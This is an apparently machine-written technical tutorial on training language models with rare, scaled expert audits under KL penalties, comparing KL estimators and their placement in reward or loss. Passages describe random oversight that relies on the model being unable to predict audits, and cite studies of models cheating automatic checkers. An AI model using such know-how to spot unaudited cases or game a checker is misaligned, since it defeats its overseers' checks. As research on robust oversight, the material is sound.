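# KL penalties and adaptive KL controllers when expert reward is rare and large

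## Training on rare expert audits with a penalty for leaving the reference model

Reinforcement learning adapts a language model to a task. The model writes responses, a scorer gives each one a number called its reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely. An automated scorer, such as a set of unit tests for code, can grade every response. A developer who wants the training signal to include the judgment of an expert, such as a physician or a security engineer, can have only a small share of the responses graded that way.

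One way to train on rare expert audits is to choose responses for audit at random, with a known probability, and scale up each audited reward to account for the responses that weren't audited. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a fixed copy of the model. The expert rewards are then rare and large, while the penalty applies to every response. In theory, the best model under this combination is the same one that auditing every response would have given. The proof relies on assumptions that ordinary training code can break, and expert corrections may not last when it does.

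### Policy, reward and the policy gradient

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The product of these probabilities along a response y is the probability of the whole response, π(y). The model is called a *policy* when it is treated as this probability distribution over responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) treated GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as a policy and trained it on human judgments. They started from the pretrained model and raised the policy's expected reward, which is the average of r(y) over prompts and the responses the policy samples.

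Raising that average takes a trick, because an expert's verdict comes with no derivative. Nobody can compute how a physician's score would change if one of the model's weights moved slightly. The model's own probabilities do have derivatives, though. Expected reward is the sum over responses of π(y) r(y), its gradient is the sum of r(y) ∇π(y), and ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y). Therefore

∇ E[ r(y) ] = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ]

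with both averages over responses sampled from the policy. This is the score-function form of the policy gradient, and the algorithm that follows it directly goes by the name REINFORCE. Sample a response, score it, find the direction in parameter space that would raise the response's log-probability, and step in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward. A negative reward reverses the step. A reward of zero contributes nothing.

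### Why audit a random share of the outputs

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for sparse random oversight on his AI control blog, which the reference site Arbital carries. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes an automated system that flips a heavily biased coin before each decision and consults a human only if it lands heads, for example with probability 0.001%. At such rates, one person can oversee many machines at once and spend minutes or hours on a decision that a machine made in seconds.

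The audited cases also have to be chosen at random. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes labelling a random subset of cases, chosen after the system has acted, and using it as online training data. As long as the learner cannot predict which cases will be chosen, the labelled cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well on them must also behave well on the others, which a fixed audit set does not guarantee.

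In 2016 Christiano called the wider setting semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes, but its performance counts on all of them. In one variant the agent requests the labels it would find most useful; in another, episodes are labelled at random. The simplest method discards the unlabelled episodes and runs an ordinary algorithm on the rest, but it learns slowly. Christiano hoped for a better method, in which the agent learns easily obtained signals that predict the hard-to-obtain reward.

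Several groups have since tried this on language models. *TraPO* (2025) bases rewards on true answers for labelled examples and on agreement among the model's own answers for unlabelled ones, and comes close to full supervision with 10% of the labels. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surpassed fully supervised models with the same share. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) uses the active variant, selecting which samples to send for annotation. All of these methods guess the missing rewards, and a systematically wrong guess biases training. Scaled audits instead set missing rewards to zero and scale up the audited ones to compensate.

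Some evidence suggests that auditing part of the output can be enough. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, with an automatic checker that looked only at the last two. Without audits, the checker came to accept 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When an audit revealed the true label of each accepted response with probability one quarter, and training used those labels to counteract the errors, correctness reached 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when every accepted response was audited. However, a quarter is a high audit rate, and the task is a toy. If only one response in a hundred is audited, the size of the individual rewards also becomes a problem.

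Christiano considered rewards ranging from a cent to $10,000 per decision. When the important decisions are rare, he advised sampling them more often in training and scaling their rewards down by the same factor. This keeps the expected total reward correct and gives the optimizer rewards of roughly the same size. Scaling up the reward of a rare audit applies the same correction in reverse. It also keeps the expected total correct, but it turns rewards of ordinary size into rare, very large ones.

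### The scaled audit reward

Let q be the probability that an expert audits a response, and let m be 1 if the audit happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *scaled audit reward* is

m · r(y) / q

which is the expert's reward divided by q for an audited response, and zero for any other. For a fixed response its mean is q · r/q + (1 − q) · 0 = r, the true reward. Its mean square is q · r²/q² = r²/q, and subtracting the squared mean leaves the variance:

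r²/q − r² = r² (1 − q)/q

With r = 1 and q = 0.01, the scaled reward is 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1, equal to r, but its variance is 99, so its standard deviation is almost ten times r.

Dividing the reward by q matters because the objective also includes a penalty computed on all responses. Leaving out the factor 1/q would shrink the expected reward but not the penalty, so with a 1% audit the expert's opinion would have a hundredth of its intended weight relative to the penalty. If the objective contained only reward, leaving out the factor would shrink every expected gradient by the same amount, and a larger learning rate would make up for it.

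Statisticians have used this correction since Horvitz and Thompson published it in 1952. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposed punishing a detected violation with a negative reward inversely proportional to the chance of detection. He traced the principle to Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that punishment must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty". Saunders found that the chance of detection is hard to know. Random audits largely remove this difficulty because the developer sets the audit probability q, but only if the expert recognizes every fault in the audited work. An expert who misses half the faults halves the average penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) addresses a related problem, rewards misreported at known rates, by building a surrogate reward whose mean is the true reward.

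Predicting the expert reward can remove much of the noise. If a test suite or a learned model gives a prediction s(y) for every response, the reward can be set to s + m(r − s)/q. Its mean is still r, and its variance is (r − s)²(1 − q)/q. With r = 1, s = 0.9 and q = 0.01, the variance is 0.99, a hundredth of what it was without the prediction. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses an estimator of this form to grade AI agents. The estimate stays unbiased even when the prediction model is wrong, provided that independent draws decide the audits, with probabilities fixed in advance.

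Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, used the same formula as a training reward. Their cheap test gave a passing answer 1.2, and they audited 28% of passing answers. They wanted cheats that passed the test to receive −0.8 on average across audited and unaudited cases, so a caught cheat received 1.2 − 2.0/0.28, or −5.94. With a 1% audit rate, it would have received about −199.

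### The KL-regularized objective and its optimum

The penalty compares the policy with a *reference policy*, π_ref, a frozen model that is usually the checkpoint where training began. For any one response the *log-ratio* is log π(y) − log π_ref(y). It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy:

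KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) ]

The KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Individual log-ratios can be positive or negative, but their average is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The divergence is large when the policy puts substantial probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model.

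Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β times the log-ratio from the reward of each response. They either held β, the *KL coefficient*, constant or varied it to reach a chosen divergence. They used the penalty to keep the policy's outputs varied and, in their writing-style tasks, coherent and on topic. It also kept the policy close to the kind of text on which their learned reward model was reliable. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most implementations of training from human feedback still use a KL penalty as of 2026.

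One reason to stay near the reference model is that a reward model can go wrong on unfamiliar text. That reason is much weaker when an expert reads what the current policy wrote. Fluency and variety still need protecting, perhaps more than usual when individual rewards run to 100. But the penalty contains no information about which answers are right. Moya and colleagues argue that regularization in general uses only the policy and the automatic checker, so it cannot guarantee fewer errors without also losing correct answers.

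Put together, the two terms give the KL-regularized objective:

J(π) = E[ r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Its optimum has a closed form. Multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by the total Z so that the results sum to one:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log( π_opt(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. Substitute this for r in the objective. The terms in log π_ref cancel, and what remains is

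J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only at π = π_opt, so π_opt is the unique maximizer. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this result without calculus, using only the non-negativity of KL. He also notes that control theorists had the formula years before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

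The *two-response example*, which uses invented numbers, illustrates the formula. A model can give only two answers to a prompt, one good and one bad. The reference policy gives the bad answer 20% of the time. An expert would score the bad answer −1 and the good one 0, and β is 0.5.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward r | exp(r/β) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
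| Bad | 20% | −1 | 0.135 | 0.027 | 3.3% |
| Good | 80% | 0 | 1 | 0.800 | 96.7% |

The products sum to Z = 0.827, and dividing by Z gives a bad-answer rate of 3.3% at the optimum. The rate stays above zero because removing the last few percentage points would increase the KL penalty more than the reward. The objective is −0.2 at the reference, −0.112 for a policy that never gives the bad answer (all of it from the KL penalty), and −0.095 at the optimum, where the KL is 0.124 nats.

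In the example, at q = 0.01, the expert sees a bad answer from the reference policy about once in 500 responses, and each time the reward is −100. Estimating the average reward with the same precision as full auditing requires about 125 times as many responses, but only about 1.25 times as many audits. Rare auditing therefore uses the expert's time almost as efficiently as full auditing, if the training procedure really does average out the noise. Without the division by q, the average reward for a bad answer would be −0.01, and the optimal policy would give bad answers 19.7% of the time, barely less than the reference policy's 20%.

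### Why the scaling leaves the optimum unchanged

Replacing r(y) in the objective with m · r(y)/q makes the first term an average over both sampled responses and audit draws. For every response, the average over audit draws is r(y), so the first term is still E[ r(y) ] for every policy. The KL term does not contain the reward, so it does not change either. J is therefore the same function of the policy as under full auditing, with the same gradient everywhere and the same maximum. In the two-response example, that maximum is 3.3% at any audit rate above zero, including q = 1 and q = 0.01.

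This argument depends on the objective being linear in reward. The formula for the optimum is exponential in reward, and the average of the exponentials of noisy rewards generally differs from the exponential of their average. Suppose an algorithm weights each sampled response by exp(reward/β), using the scaled reward. In the example, a bad answer would get weight 1 in the 99% of cases without an audit and practically 0 in the audited 1%, for an average of 0.99 instead of the correct 0.135. The resulting bad-answer rate would be 19.8%. The guarantee covers methods that follow the gradient of J, but not methods that plug noisy rewards into the closed form.

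Related results are consistent with this. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove that zero-mean noise in the reward leaves the REINFORCE gradient unbiased and adds variance that falls with the number of sampled responses. Li and colleagues show that weighting audited rewards by the inverse of the audit probability gives the same expected gradient as a full audit, again by linearity. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies a learner that picks repeatedly among a few actions. The learner observes noisy rewards, but the objective contains only their means, and the optimum is the closed form above. The noise in that setting has tails no heavier than those of a standard normal distribution. A reward that jumps between 0 and 100 far exceeds that limit, so the learning speeds proved there don't apply, but the optimum still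 does.

The proof holds only if β stays fixed, because the optimum depends on β. In the example, the bad-answer rate at the optimum would be 8.4% if β were 1. A controller that changes β during the run in response to measured KL therefore changes the optimum. If audits affect the measured KL, the optimum depends on which responses the expert happened to see.

Training also needs small steps, because the scaled reward is right only on average, and training has to average it over many updates before the policy moves far. In the example, at the optimum, a good answer has a net reward of −0.095 after the KL penalty is subtracted. An unaudited bad answer has +0.905, because the policy now gives it less often than the reference does, so the penalty term raises its net reward. An audited bad answer has −99.095. One bad answer in 100 is audited, so bad answers also average −0.095, and the expected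 gradient is zero. Individual updates still move the policy, and how far it drifts between audits depends on the step size.

Standard optimizers also treat large gradients differently from small ones. Clipping caps large gradients, and adaptive methods such as Adam divide each step by a running measure of recent gradient size. Li and colleagues note that both break the equality for parameter steps even where it holds for the raw gradient. As a rough illustration, if each response's contribution is capped at 10, a contribution of 100 that occurs once in a hundred responses averages 0.1 instead of 1, while the penalty's contributions of less than 1 are unchanged.

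Noise can lower accuracy even when the expected gradient is right. In one of their coding environments, Li and colleagues compared two unbiased audit corrections with a biased, less noisy scheme that had the same audit budget. On new problems, the first unbiased correction ended 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points less accurate than the biased scheme, and the second ended 8.0 to 11.5 points less accurate. A full audit, which has the same expected update as the second correction, stayed within about two points of the biased scheme. None of these runs had a KL term, so a KL penalty cannot explain the lower accuracy. If a run with rare audits and a KL penalty does badly, noise may likewise be the problem, and removing the penalty would not fix it.

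Finally, the gradient estimate has to be unbiased for both the reward term and the KL term. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, gives a biased estimate for the reward term in its usual form. It samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. A single very large reward inflates that standard deviation, so the division cancels most of the scaling. Li and colleagues show that in a group of eight, the result can never fall below −2.47, whether the raw reward was −6 or −600. For a group with four cheating answers and four failed ones, they calculated that scaled audits would on average push the cheating answers up by 0.016, whereas a full audit would push them down by 0.468. Leaving out the division makes the gradient unbiased again. For the KL term, training code estimates the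 divergence from sampled responses using one of several formulas, and a formula that gives the right value on average can still give the wrong gradient.

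## Choosing a KL estimator and where to put it

The KL divergence is an average over too many responses to compute exactly, so it has to be estimated from samples. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares how accurately three formulas, called k1, k2 and k3, estimate its value. Training uses the gradient of the divergence, however, and the formula that did best in that comparison gives the wrong gradient in both places where training code can put it.

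### Measuring the divergence

For a sampled response y, let ℓ be the log-ratio and let ρ be the ratio π_ref(y)/π(y), so that ℓ = −log ρ. Then

k1 = ℓ

k2 = ℓ²/2

k3 = ℓ + ρ − 1

The average of k1 equals the KL divergence, but when the two policies are close, nearly half of its values are negative. Schulman had used k2 in his code because it is never negative and each value measures how far apart the two probabilities are. The average of k2 is a different member of the family of distances called f-divergences, which also includes KL. When two distributions are close, all smooth f-divergences are approximately equal up to a constant factor. That factor is the same for k2 and KL, so the bias of k2 is small near the reference policy.

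k3 reduces the noise in k1 without adding bias. The average of ρ over the policy's samples is 1, because π(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y) sums to the total probability of the reference policy. Adding any multiple of ρ − 1 to k1 therefore leaves the average unchanged. It can also reduce the noise, because ρ is high where ℓ is low. The best multiple depends on both distributions and is hard to compute. Schulman chose 1, which guarantees that k3 is never negative, since log ρ never exceeds ρ − 1.

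He tested the formulas on two pairs of normal distributions, all with the same standard deviation. The means were 0.1 apart in the first pair and 1 apart in the second, so the true KL divergences were 0.005 and 0.5. The table gives each formula's bias and the standard deviation of its single-sample estimate, both as multiples of the true KL.

| Estimator | Bias, KL = 0.005 | Std. dev., KL = 0.005 | Bias, KL = 0.5 | Std. dev., KL = 0.5 |
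|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

On these numbers, k3 looked strictly better than the other two. The first row also explains why a batch estimate from k1 can come out negative, which is ordinary sampling noise and not a sign of a bug. With 100 samples from the closer pair, the standard deviation of the batch average is twice the true KL, so the estimate falls below zero about 31% of the time. The same thing happens in the two-response example at its optimum, where the true KL is 0.124 nats. A good answer has a log-ratio of 0.19 and a bad one has −1.81, so a batch of eight responses with one bad answer averages −0.06. About 23% of batches of eight contain at least one bad answer.

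k3 does much worse when the policy has nearly stopped giving responses that the reference policy still gives. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, sampled from a narrow normal distribution and estimated its divergence from a wider one. The true value was 1.134. With 10,000 samples, k1 gave between 1.126 and 1.135 in four repetitions, while k3 gave between 0.66 and 0.98. The variance of k3 is infinite in this case, because the narrow distribution almost never produces the samples on which ρ is enormous.

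An expert correction creates the same situation. Suppose training has pushed the bad answer in the two-response example down to 0.1%, which makes the true KL 0.217 nats. About 90% of batches of 100 responses contain no bad answer, and in those batches k3 gives 0.023, roughly a tenth of the true value. If a batch contains one bad answer, k3 gives 1.96, about nine times the true value. In the same two cases, k1 gives 0.222 and 0.167. So k1 is the more accurate estimator once a correction has taken effect, even though k3 is more accurate near the reference policy.

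Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found the same weakness in a language model. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and estimated its KL from the original model, using 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. The average KL was 6.76 nats. Single-sample estimates had a standard deviation of 0.16 with k1 and 2.54 with k3, and k3 averaged only 6.28. k3 did worse because of negative reviews, which the fine-tuned model rarely wrote but the original model wrote often.

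Their own estimator still samples responses, but at each position it computes the exact KL divergence between the policy's and the reference policy's next-token distributions, then adds up the results along the response. It can do this because the model already computes a probability for every possible next token. Replacing part of the sampling with an exact sum in this way is known as Rao–Blackwellization. The resulting estimator is unbiased, never negative, and never has higher variance than k1. It reduced the standard deviation to 0.11 and adds little computation compared with running the model.

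### The two parts of the gradient

An estimator's average is the sum over responses of π(y) k(y), and both factors depend on the policy's parameters. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

∇ E[k] = E[ k ∇log π ] + E[ ∇k ]

The first term, the score-function part, accounts for changes in how often the policy gives each response. The second, the path-wise part, accounts for changes in k for a given response. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) showed that many training programs compute only one of the two.

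With the penalty *in reward*, the program subtracts βk from the reward as a fixed number, and the policy gradient multiplies it by ∇log π, which produces only the first term. With the penalty *in loss*, the program adds βk to the loss and differentiates it. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it misses the parameters' effect on sampling and produces only the second term. One term is usually not enough, but for some formulas for k the missing term is zero.

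| Estimator | In reward | In loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Correct KL gradient | Zero on average |
| k2 | Wrong gradient | Correct KL gradient |
| k3 | KL gradient minus forward-KL gradient | Forward-KL gradient |

Take k1 first. The reference policy is frozen, so ∇ℓ is simply ∇log π, and its average is the sum of ∇π(y) over all responses. Probabilities always sum to one, so that sum is zero. The path-wise part vanishes, and k1 in reward has the correct gradient,

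∇ KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ ℓ ∇log π ]

For the same reason, the reference policy drops out of the gradient of k1 in loss, so the term applies no penalty. The remaining gradient has the same effect as subtracting the constant β from every response's reward, which adds noise but changes nothing on average. In Tang and Munos's simulations with 100 possible responses, a policy trained only on this term drifted at random, and its divergence from the reference policy grew. A developer could run k1 in loss at any β, see expert corrections survive, and wrongly conclude that they had survived a KL penalty.

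Differentiating k2 gives ℓ∇ℓ, which is ℓ∇log π, the correct gradient again, so k2 has an unbiased gradient even though it is a biased estimate of the divergence. Liu and colleagues proved that k2 in loss and k1 in reward have the same expected gradient when the samples come from the policy being updated and the whole response is treated as a single action. Applied to one token at a time, k2 in loss leaves out each token's effect on later tokens.

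### Why k3 in the loss has a different optimum

The gradient of k3 for a fixed response is (1 − ρ)∇log π. The ∇log π term averages to zero over the policy's samples, and −ρ∇log π has the same average over those samples as −∇log π has over the reference policy's. That average is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the *forward KL*, which measures divergence in the opposite direction. It is large when the policy rarely produces responses that are common under the reference policy.

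Tang and Munos call this effect incidental. Adding any multiple λ of ρ − 1 keeps the measured KL right on average, but differentiating the result gives λ times the forward-KL gradient. All the restraint therefore comes from a term Schulman added to reduce noise. With λ = 2 the penalty would be twice as strong, and with λ = 0 it would be gone.

A policy trained this way maximizes E[r] − β KL(π_ref ‖ π), subject to its probabilities summing to one. At the maximum, r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) has to equal the same constant λ* for every response, which gives

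π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ* − r(y))

In the two-response example, with β = 0.5, the probabilities sum to one when λ* is 0.430. The good answer then has probability 0.5 · 0.8/0.430, or 93.0%, and the bad one 0.5 · 0.2/1.430, or 7.0%. The correct KL gradient would lower the bad answer's probability to 3.3%. A run in which the expert graded every response would also settle at 7.0%, so rare auditing doesn't cause the difference.

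Putting k3 in the reward is worse. The two parts of k3's gradient sum to the true KL gradient, so putting k3 in the reward gives the true gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. Near the reference policy, these two nearly cancel. Further away, k3 is large and positive for a response that has become much rarer than it was under the reference policy, and subtracting k3 from the reward makes that response rarer still. In the example, at 0.1% bad answers, this penalty would push the bad answer further from its reference probability. That may help with this one correction, but the penalty would also drive out any good response that had become rare. Putting k2 in the reward has the same fault, since k2 is also positive whichever way the probability has moved.

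Using k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss recovers the full KL gradient, since each placement supplies one of its two terms.

### Responses sampled from an older policy

Training programs commonly take several optimizer steps on one batch, or generate responses on separate machines while training continues. The responses then come from an older policy, π_old, so an average over them is not an average over the current policy. The standard remedy multiplies each response's contribution by the importance weight w = π(y)/π_old(y).

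Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, pointed out that GRPO weights its reward term this way but not its KL term. They proposed differentiating w · k3 instead of k3. The weight accounts for old samples, and because it depends on the current policy, it also adds a term to the gradient. The product rule gives w k3 ∇log π + w ∇k3, which contains both parts. The weighted formula therefore follows the gradient of the correct KL divergence even on the first step, when w equals 1 for every response.

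Liu and colleagues proposed a different repair. They compute the coefficient of ∇log π when the penalty is in the loss, which is ℓ for k2 and 1 − ρ for k3, then hold it fixed and weight it as they would a reward. This gives the correct KL gradient with k2, but with k3 it gives a correctly weighted forward-KL gradient, so the optimum in the example would still be 7.0%. "Importance-weighted k3" can refer to either repair, so a developer who sees the term needs to check which one the program uses.

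Missing weights matter most just after a correction. If π_old still gave the bad answer 20% of the time and the current policy gives it 3.3% of the time, the batch contains about six times as many bad answers as the current policy would produce. With unweighted k2 in the loss, the expected pull back towards the reference policy is then 5.6 times as strong as it should be. Putting the penalty in the reward usually avoids this problem, because proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm usually used with that placement, weights the whole reward.

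The weight for a whole response is the product of its per-token weights, so it varies enormously when the response is long. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), practical programs therefore use one weight per token when the KL penalty is in the reward. This keeps the noise down, but the gradient is no longer exactly that of the whole-response KL.

### Experiments with language models

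Shah and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of k1 and k3 in the two placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, always using fresh samples. An automatic checker graded every answer, and the final scores are averaged over 32 answers per question and three seeds.

k1 in loss was erratic, as its noise would suggest. The Llama runs were unstable at every β except 0.1. The Qwen run was stable at 0.05, where it performed like a run without a penalty, and unstable at 1. (The paper's text and a figure caption disagree about which of the values in between caused trouble.) k3 in reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β for both models.

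k1 in reward and k3 in loss both trained stably, and both did better at smaller β. At 0.05, k1 in reward scored higher. For Qwen, the average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama the pattern reversed, with a 16% advantage in mathematics and 4% in the sciences. In a further Qwen experiment, with β = 0.1, putting either estimator in both places also beat k3 in loss. Since k3 in both places has the correct gradient, that result suggests that the gradient matters, and not some other property of k1.

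The ranking also held when an older version of the policy had generated the samples. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on an arithmetic puzzle with β = 0.005 at three levels of delay between sampling and training. Training was stable with k1 in reward or k3 in loss, and unstable with k1 in loss, k3 in reward or no KL penalty. The same pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at the middle delay, and k1 in reward again scored higher than k3 in loss on every evaluation.

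Other evidence makes the advantage of the correct gradient look less certain. Liu and colleagues trained 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5-Math models with β = 0.5. k2 in loss kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 in loss did, but scored slightly lower. The larger model averaged 29.6 on mathematics with k2, 31.4 with k3 and 41.4 with no penalty. A penalty this strong held both models back, so k3's weaker restraint probably helped. In general, the same β produces penalties of different strength with different estimators, so part of any difference in scores may come from strength and not from the direction of the gradient.

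Tang and Munos avoided the difficulty by plotting reward against measured KL. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and β = 0.001, the correct gradient and k3 in loss gave similar curves. The policy had stayed close to the reference, where the two directions of KL are nearly equal. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model by minimizing the KL divergence between them. The two models' distributions started far apart. The correct gradient reduced the divergence steadily, while k3 in loss made little progress.

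k3 can also fail simply because ρ becomes too large. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, worked with diffusion language models, which fill in a whole response over several passes and do not write it from left to right. Such models have no natural token-by-token probabilities, so the researchers computed one log-ratio for each whole response. That makes ρ the exponential of a number that grows with length. On Sudoku puzzles, training with k3 stalled at a low reward, training with k1 collapsed midway, and training with k2 reached the highest reward.

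Amini and colleagues tested whether a less noisy gradient helps. Their gradient estimator differentiates the exact next-token divergences and adds a term for how earlier tokens affect which contexts the policy reaches. Over five repetitions of the film-review task, reward and KL varied widely between runs with the ordinary gradient estimate (equivalent to k1 in reward), but not with the new one. They then trained 18 models with each estimator, with β between 0.01 and 0.1. Of the models with the best available reward for their KL, 76% were trained with the new estimator.

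None of these experiments had rare, large rewards. Most measured skills the model was already learning from frequent rewards, not whether it kept a correction learned from a few audits. We have to work that out from the gradients.

### The pull on a suppressed answer

In the two-response example, the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of the bad answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that answer's probability. The expert's reward of −1 pushes the log-odds down with an expected gradient of magnitude p(1 − p), at any audit rate. The penalty pushes them back up. With k1 in reward or k2 in loss, its expected gradient is β p(1 − p) times the gap between the reference log-odds and the current log-odds. With k3 in loss, it is β(0.2 − p).

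| Bad-answer rate | Expert's push down | Pull up, k1 in reward | Pull up, k3 in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0% | 0.065 | 0.039 | 0.065 |
| 3.3% | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.095 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.100 |

The table uses β = 0.5, and the expert's push and the penalty's pull balance at the two optima, 3.3% under k1 and 7.0% under k3. Below those rates, the expert's push fades as the bad answer becomes rarer, because the policy seldom gives the answer and so seldom receives the reward. The pull under k1 fades almost as fast, to about 0.0055β at 0.1%. The pull under k3 grows towards its limit of 0.2β, and at 0.1% it is 0.199β, 36 times as strong as under k1.

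An expert could hold the bad answer at 0.1% with a reward of about −2.8 under k1. Under k3 in the loss, that would take a reward of about −100, even if every response were audited. If only 1% of responses were audited, each audited bad answer would receive a scaled reward of about −10,000.

k3 delivers this pull in rare, very large updates, which matters as much as the pull's size. At 0.1%, the policy gives the bad answer once in a thousand responses. Each time, ρ is 200, so ∇log π is multiplied by 1 − 200, or −199. This has the same effect as a reward of 199β for giving the bad answer, or 99.5 at β = 0.5. Under k1 the equivalent reward is 2.6. A developer who chose k3 for its low variance would by now have a penalty that is itself a rare, very large signal. Its multiplier has a variance of about 40, compared with 0.03 for the log-ratio. Liu and colleagues show that this variance always equals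 the chi-squared divergence of the reference policy from the current one, which can become very large when a policy drops some of the reference policy's responses.

The k3 signal also counteracts the audit. With q = 0.01, an audited bad answer receives a scaled reward of −100, and the penalty adds 99.5, leaving only −0.5. The 99 in every hundred bad answers that go unaudited each receive the full 99.5. Under k1, the penalty would add 2.6 to each bad answer, so an audited one would keep a net reward of about −97. Some upward pull is right under either estimator, since 0.1% is below both optima, but under k3 a single unaudited bad answer can push the policy back up almost as hard as an audit pushed it down.

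These numbers assume that one token separates the good answer from the bad one, as with "yes" or "no" to a question about whether two drugs are safe together. GRPO computes k3 for each token, so k3 affects a correction most when the correction is concentrated in a single token. If the same 200-fold fall in probability were spread evenly over ten tokens, ρ would be only 1.7 at each of them and the multiplier −0.7.

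When an expert rewards a good response that the reference policy rarely gives, the comparison reverses, and k3 pulls the policy back less than k1 does. As the response becomes more common, k1's multiplier, the log-ratio, keeps growing, while k3's multiplier, 1 − ρ, never exceeds 1. Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent answer 0.1% of the time and the policy now gives it half the time. The log-ratio is then 6.2 and 1 − ρ is 0.998. The expected downward pull on the answer's log-odds is 1.73β under k1 and 0.50β under k3. If the expert scores that answer 1 and everything else 0, with β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the answer only 0.7% of the time under k1, but 50% of the time with k3 in the loss.

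k3 in loss therefore resists removing common bad behaviour but allows the policy to take up rare good behaviour. This may help explain its good record in mathematics and coding, where training mostly makes successful solutions more frequent. An expert audit that looks for dangerous advice or security flaws mostly does the opposite. For that purpose k1 in reward is the safer choice, and veRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, three common training libraries, all offer it as a setting. k2 in loss is a reasonable substitute where the program needs the penalty in the loss, provided that it weights old samples.

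### Clipping and normalizing the penalty

Even the correct estimator can give wrong results if the program alters its values afterwards. Some programs clip each log-ratio to between −τ and τ so that a few extreme samples don't dominate a batch. A smaller τ reduces sampling noise, but it also changes the objective, and drawing more samples does not remove the resulting error. Tang, Chen and He (2026) analysed this trade-off in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*.

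For a suppressed answer, clipping k1 in reward weakens the pull back to the reference policy. At 0.1% bad answers and τ = 2, the log-ratio of −5.3 is clipped to −2, and the expected pull falls from 0.0055β to 0.0022β. The optimum in the example stays at 3.3% bad answers, because the log-ratios there are within the clipping range. Setting τ = 1 clips the bad answer's log-ratio at that optimum, and the penalty can then add at most 0.5 to a bad answer's reward. This never offsets the expert's −1, so training drives the probability of a bad answer towards zero.

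That differs from the optimum of the clipped objective, which is at 7.4%. The difference comes from the path-wise part of the gradient, which is zero for k1 only because every response contributes to the sum. Clipping removes some of those contributions. Clipping in reward happens to favour the expert in this example, but by removing the limit on how far the policy can move.

Normalizing rewards over a batch, as GRPO does over a group, shrinks a large audited reward but does not change a KL penalty in the loss. If one response in a batch of 256 has a reward of −100 and the rest have zero, the standard deviation is about 6.2, so the penalty becomes about six times stronger relative to the audited reward.

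If the KL penalty is part of the reward, dividing by the batch's standard deviation shrinks an audit's reward and the penalty by the same factor. But when the expert is the only other source of reward, a batch without an audit contains only the penalty. β multiplies every value in that batch, so the division cancels it, and the penalty has the same strength whether the developer set β to 0.5 or 0.0005. In the example, at the optimum with β = 0.5, the standard deviation in a large unaudited batch is 0.18, so normalization makes the penalty 5.6 times too strong, and the batch has no expert reward to offset it.

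Liu and colleagues suggest a floor on the standard deviation, for example 0.1, to stop normalization from inflating tiny differences. That floor would not help here because the standard deviation, 0.18, is already above it. Not dividing by the standard deviation solves the problem for both placements. Subtracting an average reward is harmless as long as the average for each response excludes its own reward.

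## Weighing a penalty on every token against one reward at the end

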